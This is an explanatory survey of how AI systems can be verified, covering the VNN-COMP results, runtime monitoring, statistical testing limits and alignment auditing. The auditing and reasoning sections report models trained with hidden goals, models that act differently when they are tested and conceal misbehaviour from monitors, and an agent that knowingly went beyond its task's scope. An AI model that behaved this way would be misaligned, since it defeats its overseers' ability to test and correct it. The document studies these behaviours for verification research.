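Most questions in the competition are about robustness to small changes. An image classifier is robust at an image if it assigns the same label to every image whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount ε. To prove this, a verifier shows that the correct label scores higher than every other label for all images in this set, and the proof does not cover images outside it.

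The newest results, from July 2026, are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3,373 questions about 467 networks in the main track. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having the coding agent Claude Code write the program.

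The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tests.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 13,000 | Rules for aircraft advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 2025 | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if colour values change by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
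| VGG16 image classifier | 2025 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | At most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

These shares don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary network. Researchers who propose a test choose its questions, and the competing teams vote on which tests count towards the main track. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed images for which simple bounds were enough or a counterexample was easy to find.

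The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also has image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 questions about them in 2026. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region itself into small boxes. The vision transformers, by contrast, have 3,072 inputs that can vary at once. Their attention layers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than the output of a ReLU unit.

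Splitting accounts for many of the proofs. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample by gradient steps and then calculates linear bounds, first with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The gap in proofs would probably be smaller on unselected properties, since several tests exclude properties that simple bounds can prove.

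Verifiers contain errors. In a 2025 test with 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find by ordinary search, one verifier reported 12 of the properties as true and another reported 18. Rounding also causes disagreements, because the same input can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers want every "holds" verdict to eventually come with a proof that another program can check.

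Sampling can miss violations, so it cannot replace a proof. The competitor SobolBox searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and may report that a property holds if none of them violates it. In 2025 it reported that 816 of 1,080 properties of a sentence classifier held. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the same properties and found counterexamples to the other 647.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

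Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds are tight. At each training step, they calculate intervals that contain the network's outputs for every input in a region around a training image, and adjust the weights so that even the worst outputs within those intervals give the right label. This tends to leave fewer units that can switch on or off within the region, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

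Networks trained in this way are less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks correctly label more than 95 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained in this way labelled 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network keeps the correct label under every change of up to 2/255 per colour value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the shares were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

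Even these networks can take a long time to verify. A wider version of the first network labelled 85.4 percent of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.3 percent. It reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer on another 14.3 percent, so the true share of robust images may be higher than for the narrower network.

Networks can also be made harder to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch, without changing the function it computes. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

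### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network's units, but it certifies a different classifier and allows a small chance of error. To classify an image, this smoothed classifier runs the original network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most frequent label with probability p, which is above ½. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then keeps its label under every change to the image shorter than

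σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the network's labels, in which a flat boundary separates the images with the most frequent label from all others. Moving the image a distance d towards this boundary lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above ½ as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

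Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from noisy copies of the input. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a certified distance of about 0.62 when σ = 0.25. Using 100,000 copies would raise the distance only to about 0.95, even if all of them agreed.

The method works for a network of any size because it only needs the outputs. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and certified correct labels within a distance of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images. These distances are small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.62 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture alters each value by less than half of 1/255.

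For the email agent, the company would first have to define a small change to an email, such as replacing up to three words. A guarantee for all emails that differ from a harmless one by at most three replaced words would not cover a completely different email written by an attacker.

### Proofs about language models

The competition's sentence classifier shows how far current verifiers are from handling language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the lists into two classes. One version recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated misspelled and reworded versions of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the lists for all these versions. The verifier checks whether the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

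A proof therefore covers only the small network. A new rewording may fall outside the box, because nobody has proved anything about the language model that produces the numbers. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Kaulen and colleagues note that such a classifier could screen the inputs of a larger system. The company could put one in front of its agent, but proofs about boxes would not show that the classifier catches every harmful email.

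Researchers use compact proofs to try to prove statements about the transformer itself. These proofs draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what calculation a network's weights perform. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but with ten numbers there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs to run.

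A shorter proof can use the fact that the model gives the most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. The proof bounds how much attention the smaller numbers can draw away and how much this can change the output. It can do this by considering a few numbers at a time instead of whole lists, and it guarantees a minimum accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the model gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that looks like noise. A proof has to assume the worst about each small irregularity, and these worst cases add up even if they would mostly cancel in practice. Larger models have more layers in which such errors can build up, and nobody has a complete account of how these models work. *ZonoGPT*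 (2026), from the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT, aims to extend a different method, abstract interpretation, to large GPT models.

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Some current language models have a trillion, about 7,000 times as many. The properties differ much more than the sizes do. The proofs for VGG16 cover slightly altered versions of particular images, and each concerns a single run of the network. No existing verifier comes close to proving that the email agent never leaks a record. Such a proof would have to cover every possible email, and it would have to cover thousands of runs of the model in sequence, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input.

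## Limited observation: when a safe and an unsafe system look the same

The neural network verifiers described above read every weight of the network they check. A company that rents its email agent from a vendor may have only a log of the agent's messages. Suppose the log records the time and recipient of each message but not the attachments. An agent that sends a supplier the price list every Monday at nine then produces the same log as one that sends the customer table instead, so nobody can tell from the log which agent the company has.

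### Indistinguishable systems

If two systems give a verifier exactly the same observations, it has no basis for telling them apart and must give both the same verdict. If one has the property and the other lacks it, that verdict is wrong for one of them. A verifier can therefore determine from its observations whether a system has a property only if all the possible systems that would produce those observations have it, or all of them lack it.

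If no such pair exists, the observations settle the question in principle, although working out the answer may still be undecidable or intractable.

More computing power does not help the company, because a faster computer would receive the same log in both cases. Honesty does not help either, because every line of the log is already true and the vendor of the leaking agent may not know about the leak. Randomizing the verdict also fails, because a verifier that passes the safe agent 90 percent of the time will pass the leaking one 90 percent of the time too.

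The company could still make its verifier sound by rejecting every agent whose log contains an outside message, but the verifier would then also reject the agent that sends the price list. To do better, the company has to observe more or rule out some possible systems. If the log also recorded the size of each attachment, a price list of 50 kilobytes would look different from a customer table of 40 megabytes, but an agent that sent 50 kilobytes of the table each week would still look like the safe one.

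Knowledge about the agent can replace observations. If the company knows that the agent's mail program can attach files only to messages for the accountant, and the log contains no such messages, the company can conclude that the agent has not yet leaked anything through attachments.

### Diagnosing a hidden fault

In control engineering, the verifier often has a complete model of a machine but cannot see which of its possible runs is taking place. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues asked when such an observer can detect a hidden fault, and called a system diagnosable if the observer always can. Bollig (2026) illustrates this in *Runtime Verification* with four tiny systems, which the table adapts to the email agent. The hidden fault is a leak through an attachment, and each minute the log gets one entry, "delivered" or "bounced". As long as nothing leaks, every entry is "delivered".

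| What the log contains from the minute of the leak onwards | When the company can be certain of a leak |
|---|---|
| Two entries "delivered", then only "bounced" | Two minutes after the leak |
| Only "delivered" | Never |
| One blank entry, then only "delivered" | Immediately |
| "Delivered" for any finite time, then only "bounced" | Eventually, but with no fixed limit |

A system is diagnosable if there is a number D such that, D steps after any fault, the observer can be certain that a fault has occurred. The systems in the first and third rows are diagnosable. The one in the last row is not, because for every D there is a run in which the bounces start more than D steps after the fault. The third system is diagnosable only because of the clock. If its log omitted the blank minute and recorded no times, the observer could not detect the leak.

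Bollig shows that an observer can miss a fault for D steps exactly when two runs produce the same observations until D steps after a fault in one of them, and the other has had no fault by then. An algorithm can search for such a pair by moving two copies of the model forward together and allowing only steps that look the same. A model with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states, few enough to search easily. If the company has a correct model of the agent, it can therefore find out before turning the agent on whether the log would be good enough to detect a fault within D steps.

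Splitting the observations between several people makes diagnosis harder. Suppose every leak leads to one complaint the next day, to either the sales or the legal department, and the two never talk. One of them learns of each leak, but if sales receives no complaint, it cannot conclude that nothing leaked, because the complaint may have gone to legal. A single observer who can detect every fault within D steps can also confirm, with a delay of D steps, that no fault occurred. Bollig shows that for several separate observers, neither ability implies the other.

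### What a runtime monitor can settle

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system as it runs and reports whether the run satisfies a property. It outputs "true" if every run that fits the observations so far satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. Once it has output "true" or "false", later observations cannot change the verdict.

Even a monitor that reads every message in full has a record of only the beginning of a run. If we know nothing about the agent, any continuation is possible. For the email rule, the monitor can output "false" after a leak but can never output "true". For the rule that the agent makes at least one backup, it can output "true" after the first backup but never "false". For the rule that the agent keeps making backups forever, it can output neither, because whatever the log shows so far, the backups might continue or stop.

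In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed a definition that separates the last rule from the other two. In the form Bollig uses, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict. This is a weak guarantee. The email rule is monitorable, but if the agent is safe, the monitor outputs "unknown" for as long as it runs.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that failure never occurs and success is eventually reached. For the email agent, this could mean that it never leaks and eventually sends the annual report. The rule is monitorable because a leak would show that the agent had broken it. But if the agent breaks the rule only by never sending the report, no monitor will detect the violation.

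Aceto and colleagues also point out that people have read the definition in two ways. The weaker reading requires only that some run leads to a verdict. Consider the rule that the agent makes a backup on the first day or keeps making backups forever. A backup on the first day satisfies the rule. Without one, the monitor can never reach a verdict, so the company gains nothing by keeping it on. This rule is monitorable only under the weaker reading.

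A monitor can reach a verdict in more cases if it can rely on facts about the agent. Suppose the agent writes "closed" in the log when it permanently gives up its access to the mail server and every other route out of the company. If no record has leaked by then, the monitor can output "true". A monitor that reads only the recipients of messages can never output "false" for the email rule, because the same recipients could appear in the log of an agent that attached only harmless files.

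### Properties that require comparing runs

For some properties, even a complete record of one run is not enough to tell whether an agent has them. One example is the earlier demand that outsiders cannot find out from the agent's replies who is a customer. Suppose somebody asks about Ms Weber, and the agent has two possible replies. An agent that always gives the same reply, whether or not she is a customer, keeps her status secret. Any single run could have come from such an agent, whatever her status and the reply, so one run cannot show that the demand is violated.

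Showing that the agent's reply depends on whether a person is a customer requires comparing two runs, one in which she is a customer and one in which she is not. The requirement that the reply not depend on her status is therefore what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs. A system has a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's runs is one of those permitted sets.

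A tester with a copy of the agent can produce both runs by changing only Ms Weber's entry in the database and asking the same question again. A monitor attached to the working agent cannot produce both, because only one run takes place, and in that run Ms Weber either is a customer or is not.

Bollig discusses a related form of secrecy called opacity. A system is opaque if every run with a secret event looks the same to an observer as some run without it, so the observer can never be certain that the event has happened. This is the opposite of what diagnosis needs. The missing attachment column that hinders the company would help somebody who wanted to hide what the agent sends.

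Opacity is also harder to check than diagnosability. An algorithm can show that a fault may go undetected by finding one pair of runs that look the same, one with the fault and one without. To show that an observer can learn a secret, it must establish that every run fitting the observations contains the secret. It therefore has to track the set of states the system could be in, and a model with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. Deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, while deciding diagnosability within a given number of steps takes polynomial time.

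Diagnosability is itself a hyperproperty, because it depends on whether runs with a fault look the same as runs without one. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) expresses it in HyperLTL, a logic for statements about several runs at once.

### Can tests of behaviour identify a model's alignment?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses indistinguishability to argue that behavioural tests cannot determine a language model's underlying alignment. In this framework, a hypothesis about a model states how it would act in every possible situation, perhaps because of an internal goal. The tester tries to infer the right hypothesis from the model's behaviour. The argument has three premises:

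1. The tester observes the model's behaviour in only finitely many different interactions.
2. The model may act differently depending on cues that correlate with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions and disagree on others.

So no such test can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of a test transcript depends on what the tester writes and how the model replies. The model replies the same way during tests under both hypotheses, so any given transcript is as likely under one as under the other.

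The first premise is true of every real test. The proof relies only on the third premise, and the other two mainly make it plausible. The third premise would be false for a very simple system. For example, if the output is known to be a straight-line function of one number, two tests determine it everywhere. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the hypothesis could be identified if models were restricted in this way, but language models can represent far more complicated behaviour.

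The second premise explains why extra tests may be useless. Without any cue, a tester who drew enough test cases at random from real use would probably notice a frequent failure. With a clear cue, the model can behave well in any number of tests and badly afterwards. (Whether current models recognise tests is a matter for the section on adversaries.)

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on this effect. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, and let I be the information, in bits, that everything the model can observe gives about whether it is being tested. The probability of any action then differs between tests and real use by at most √(2I). With I = 0.01, the difference is at most 14 percentage points. To use this limit, a tester would have to measure how much the model's entire input, including the tasks themselves, reveals about whether it is being tested, and nobody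 has an easy way to do that.

A simulation illustrates the argument. An agent has to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe path in the tests, but only half the time in later use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In later use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent. The second agent was designed to behave this way, so the simulation shows that such a pair can exist, but not how common such pairs are.

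The same paper describes an experiment with a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was deployed. On new prompts with the same instructions, the model chose the right label every time.

When the instructions were reworded but kept the same meaning, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9 percent) and often gave no valid label. It produced the deployment label correctly just once in 1,440 attempts. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a further sign that tests reveal little about the model's policy. The result also suggests that the model had learned to respond to particular phrases and had learned little about the difference between evaluation and deployment. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce a model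 that depends on such a cue, but not that they do so when nobody is trying to.

### If only behaviour matters, or if the weights are available

Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis as verifiable only if no other hypothesis would lead to the same test results. The company only needs every agent that fits the test results to obey the email rule. If two such agents would word an untested reply differently but neither ever leaks a record, the company has no reason to tell them apart. Showing that tests cannot establish the rule therefore requires a stronger third premise, in which one of the two hypotheses describes an agent that leaks.

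The argument still applies to people who care only about what a model does and not about its goals, because Santos-Grueiro's two hypotheses predict different behaviour outside the tests. These people can, though, ignore the difference between two models that would act identically in every situation for different reasons. Even for a complicated system, the third premise fails if the tests cover everything the system will ever encounter. For example, if an agent receives one of 50 fixed forms, always responds to the same form in the same way, and has no memory or other input, testing it once on each form shows how it will behave.

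The argument also assumes that the verifier can observe only the model's behaviour, which is false if the verifier can read the weights. If two models run on the same program and respond differently to some input, their weights must differ, so a verifier with the weights can always tell them apart. Agarwal's two systems with different thresholds are an example.

Access to a large network's weights replaces the problem of limited observation with intractability. The weights determine how the model responds to every email, but nobody can calculate whether any of those responses leaks a record. The verifier also needs to know about the agent's tools and mail program, which the weights do not describe. Santos-Grueiro recommends that evaluators study models' internal computations, but does not claim that current methods can provide firm guarantees.

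### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to measure how much different kinds of access help auditors in practice. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another tries to discover it. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Those with white-box access can also examine the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates for each input.

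In a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later published a copy of such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that other researchers could try their own methods on it.

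Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, in March 2026. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation, the agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

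The agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to more than 50 percent and needed only black-box access. In these tools, a second AI model writes many varied prompts, and the investigating agent receives them all with the target's responses.

One hidden behaviour was to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic gets the same answers as from an ordinary model. The agent found this behaviour after a tool asked the target to write messages a user might send. Some of these messages were written as if by Anthropic researchers, because the target's training had included such users. When the tool sent these messages back as if they came from real users, the target responded with lavish praise.

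The white-box tools had mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For one way of training the targets, it raised the agent's success rate on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the models that opposed AI regulation, the rate rose from 0 to 88 percent.

Black-box tools did best, even though an auditor with the weights can do everything that a black-box auditor can. But the experiment measured what one AI agent achieved with particular tools, and the agent often used them poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it tended to return to ordinary conversation after using a good tool five to ten times. It also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as its target. Some tools revealed the behaviour when the researchers examined their output directly, but did little to improve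 the agent's success rate.

Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations.

Finding a hidden behaviour is also easier than confirming that a model has none. The agent was looking for a behaviour known to exist, and it had ten guesses. If it found nothing in the company's email agent, this would be weak evidence of safety, because even with the best tools it missed many of the behaviours in the experiment.

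### Activations and written reasoning

Activations can distinguish two models that give the same answers. In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, an agent that counts guardrails before choosing a path must represent that count somewhere, even in tests where it chooses the safe path. An auditor who found this representation would have a reason to test the agent without guardrails.

A difference in activations does not by itself reveal a problem, because two harmless models usually differ too. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers label by the kind of text that triggers them. In *AuditBench*, the features most active in one model across 50 ordinary prompts included "AI governance and oversight". This led the agent to suspect that the model had unusual opinions about regulation, and the model's answers confirmed it when the agent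 asked about the subject.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can distinguish cases that look the same in a log of actions. In a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", as quoted by Großmann. It continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. An agent that had misunderstood its instructions could have taken the same actions, so the actions alone would not have shown that this agent knew it was exceeding them.

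Written reasoning is an output of the model, and it might not describe the calculation that produced the answer. One model might work out its decision in the text, while another might decide first and then write the same text as a justification. A tester can sometimes tell these cases apart by changing the reasoning partway through and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text.

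The studies that Großmann reviews suggest that a model's written reasoning is useful evidence but can easily become unreliable. Monitoring it can expose otherwise hidden misbehaviour, but a model trained to avoid setting off the monitor may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. A 2026 study by Kale and colleagues found that monitoring also became less reliable when agents had information about it.

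*AuditBench* also shows that models' reports about themselves can be unreliable. Models that had learned a hidden behaviour from documents admitted it in response to about 51 percent of test questions. After the models were further trained not to confess, the figure fell to about 2 percent, although they still had the behaviour.

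## Bounded resources: how much a finite number of tests can show

Suppose the company now tests the vendor's agent in a copy of its own systems and records everything the agent sends, including attachments. It can recognise every leak that happens in a test, but it has the resources to run only 10,000 tests.

This section is about what one verifier with a fixed budget can learn about one system, whereas intractability concerns how the resources a method needs grow across a whole class of systems. A method that complexity theory counts as fast can still need more computation than the verifier has. The new 3-SAT algorithms would not help the verifier, because they save time only on formulas too large to store. Testing, however, works even for networks far too large for any proof.

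### The rule of three

Suppose the agent leaks with probability p on each test email, whatever it did on the others. The probability that it leaks in none of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and 10,000 tests, this is about 0.005 percent, so the tests would almost certainly expose an agent that leaks that often. For p = 0.0001, the probability is 37 percent, so a clean result does not rule out that rate.

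By the usual convention, the company rules out every failure rate that would have made a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The highest remaining rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the agent leaks on fewer than 3 emails in 10,000. If the vendor's customers together use the agent on a billion emails, a leak rate within that bound could still mean nearly 300,000 leaks.

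The 95 percent means that an agent leaking on exactly 3 emails in 10,000 would pass all the tests only 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this agent is below the limit. If a vendor submits 20 different agents that all leak this often, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, so the company has to count the failed attempts too. Higher confidence takes relatively few extra tests, since the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6 at 99 percent and 6.9 at 99.9 percent.

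Showing a lower failure rate takes more tests. To show that the agent leaks on fewer than one email in a million, the company needs 3 million tests without a leak. If the agent leaks once in n tests, the upper limit on its leak rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then repair the agent, the company must start counting again unless it knows that the repair changed nothing else.

### Tests that are not independent or not representative

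The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose an employee picks 100 real emails at random, and a program turns each into 100 variants by changing names and dates. If the agent treats all variants of an email alike, the 10,000 tests count as only 100 independent ones. The limit is then about 3 percent, which allows up to about 30 million leaks in a billion uses.

The rule also assumes that the tests come from the same conditions as real use. The agent that leaks when asked for a whole thread will pass any number of tests that don't include such a request. If one real email in 1,000 makes the request and half of these cause a leak, a billion uses will produce about 500,000 leaks. If every test starts with an empty memory, the tests don't show how the agent will behave after collecting notes for six months.

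A smaller mismatch between the tests and actual use weakens the limit less. If no kind of email is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the leak rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so 10,000 tests without a leak give a limit of 0.3 percent. Somebody who writes emails to cause a leak does not pick them at random, so the rule gives no limit for attacks, and auditing an opponent requires other methods.

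### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such figures and examined two possible ways around the problem. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the times between failures as programmers find and fix faults. They showed that these models still require far too much testing.

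The other idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. Suppose each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and testing each version takes only 300,000 hours. But different programmers may make the same mistake on the same difficult case. If even one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Ruling this out by testing the pair would again take 3 billion hours. The company would face the same problem if it used a second language model to check the first one's mail, because both might miss the same leak.

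Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update an initial opinion with evidence. If someone initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), which is one half when s = t. By the same formula, after 10,000 clean test emails, the probability that the next billion will be clean too is about one in 100,000.

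Littlewood and Strigini write that requirements often exceed what engineers can achieve, and even more often exceed what they can demonstrate, but they do not claim that nobody can build such reliable software. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also includes a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

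### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. The table gives the distances for this and two other claims, all with 95 percent confidence.

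| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for humans, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance at which a test would detect the improvement 80 percent of the time. If the improvement were only 5 percent, the distance needed to detect it in the death rate would rise to 215 billion miles. Even 275 million miles would often not be enough, because a car exactly as safe as a human driver would cover that distance without a death only 5 percent of the time, and a car ten times safer would do so 74 percent of the time.

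By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven almost the same distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver in five US urban areas. They were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82 percent fewer than the figure of about 1,020 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the figure of about 58 for human drivers. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large.

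A separate study by IIHS, a road safety research institute, supports the result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes. It also shows how noisy small samples are. Waymo's rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where its cars had driven relatively little.

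Waymo's record does not yet support a conclusion about deaths alone, as the company acknowledges. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would need 250 million miles to show that its rate is lower, and a fleet with one death would need about 395 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets.

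Crash rates depend heavily on where a fleet drives. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe a study of one driverless service in San Francisco. Human drivers crashed less often in the areas the service used for early testing than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the service drove more in busy areas, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30 percent above the county's. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, but its figures cannot show how the cars would do in heavy snow, which its current cities do not have.

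Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, because each version alone has too few. The totals therefore describe the newest version only if updates have not made the cars worse. Waymo collected these miles after it had removed the human drivers, so they don't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who argued that test drives could not provide enough evidence before release.

### Using prior evidence

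Engineers usually know something about a car before it has driven far, for example from simulations. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

Suppose such evidence makes a regulator 90 percent sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The regulator cautiously assumes that, if the car is not that safe, its rate is just above the human one, because testing would expose a much worse car sooner. The odds in the car's favour are then 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence. They reach that level after 69 million miles without a death, because such a record is 2.1 times as likely for the good car as for the bad one. *Assessing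 the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares this figure with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Nearly all of the reduction in required miles comes from the initial 90 percent confidence. A regulator who starts at 50 percent needs 273 million miles by the same calculation, and one who starts at 10 percent needs 476 million. For the email agent, a proof about the program that controls outgoing mail could justify high initial confidence. An earlier model's good record is weaker evidence, because retraining can change a model's behavior.

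### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling estimates a small failure rate by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one email in 100,000 asks, in a manager's name, for a whole thread, and the agent leaks on a tenth of these emails and on no others. Its leak rate is one in a million, so the company would have to test about 50 million ordinary emails to see 50 leaks.

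Instead, the company uses such requests for half of its 1,000 test emails, 50,000 times their real share. About 50 of them cause a leak. To correct for the oversampling, each leak counts as 1/50,000 of a leak, so the estimated rate is 50/50,000 divided by 1,000, or one in a million. This estimate is typically off by about 14 percent.

But the company has to know how common these requests are and be right about where the leaks happen. The other 500 test emails are ordinary. If none of them leads to a leak, the leak rate on ordinary mail could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three. A cause of leaks that nobody thought of could therefore be thousands of times as frequent as the one the company has measured precisely.

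*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to apply importance sampling to a language model's output. The correction is easier here because the model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, so testers can calculate how likely a given harmful answer is instead of guessing.

A tester who doesn't know which cases are dangerous can search for them in stages. Suppose a leak requires six successive steps, such as looking up a record and then copying it into a draft, and a run has a one in ten chance of taking each step after completing the one before. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps the roughly 100 that take the first step, makes ten copies of each and continues from there. After six stages and about 6,000 partial runs, around 100 runs have leaked. Multiplying the six one-tenth shares gives a leak rate of one in a million.

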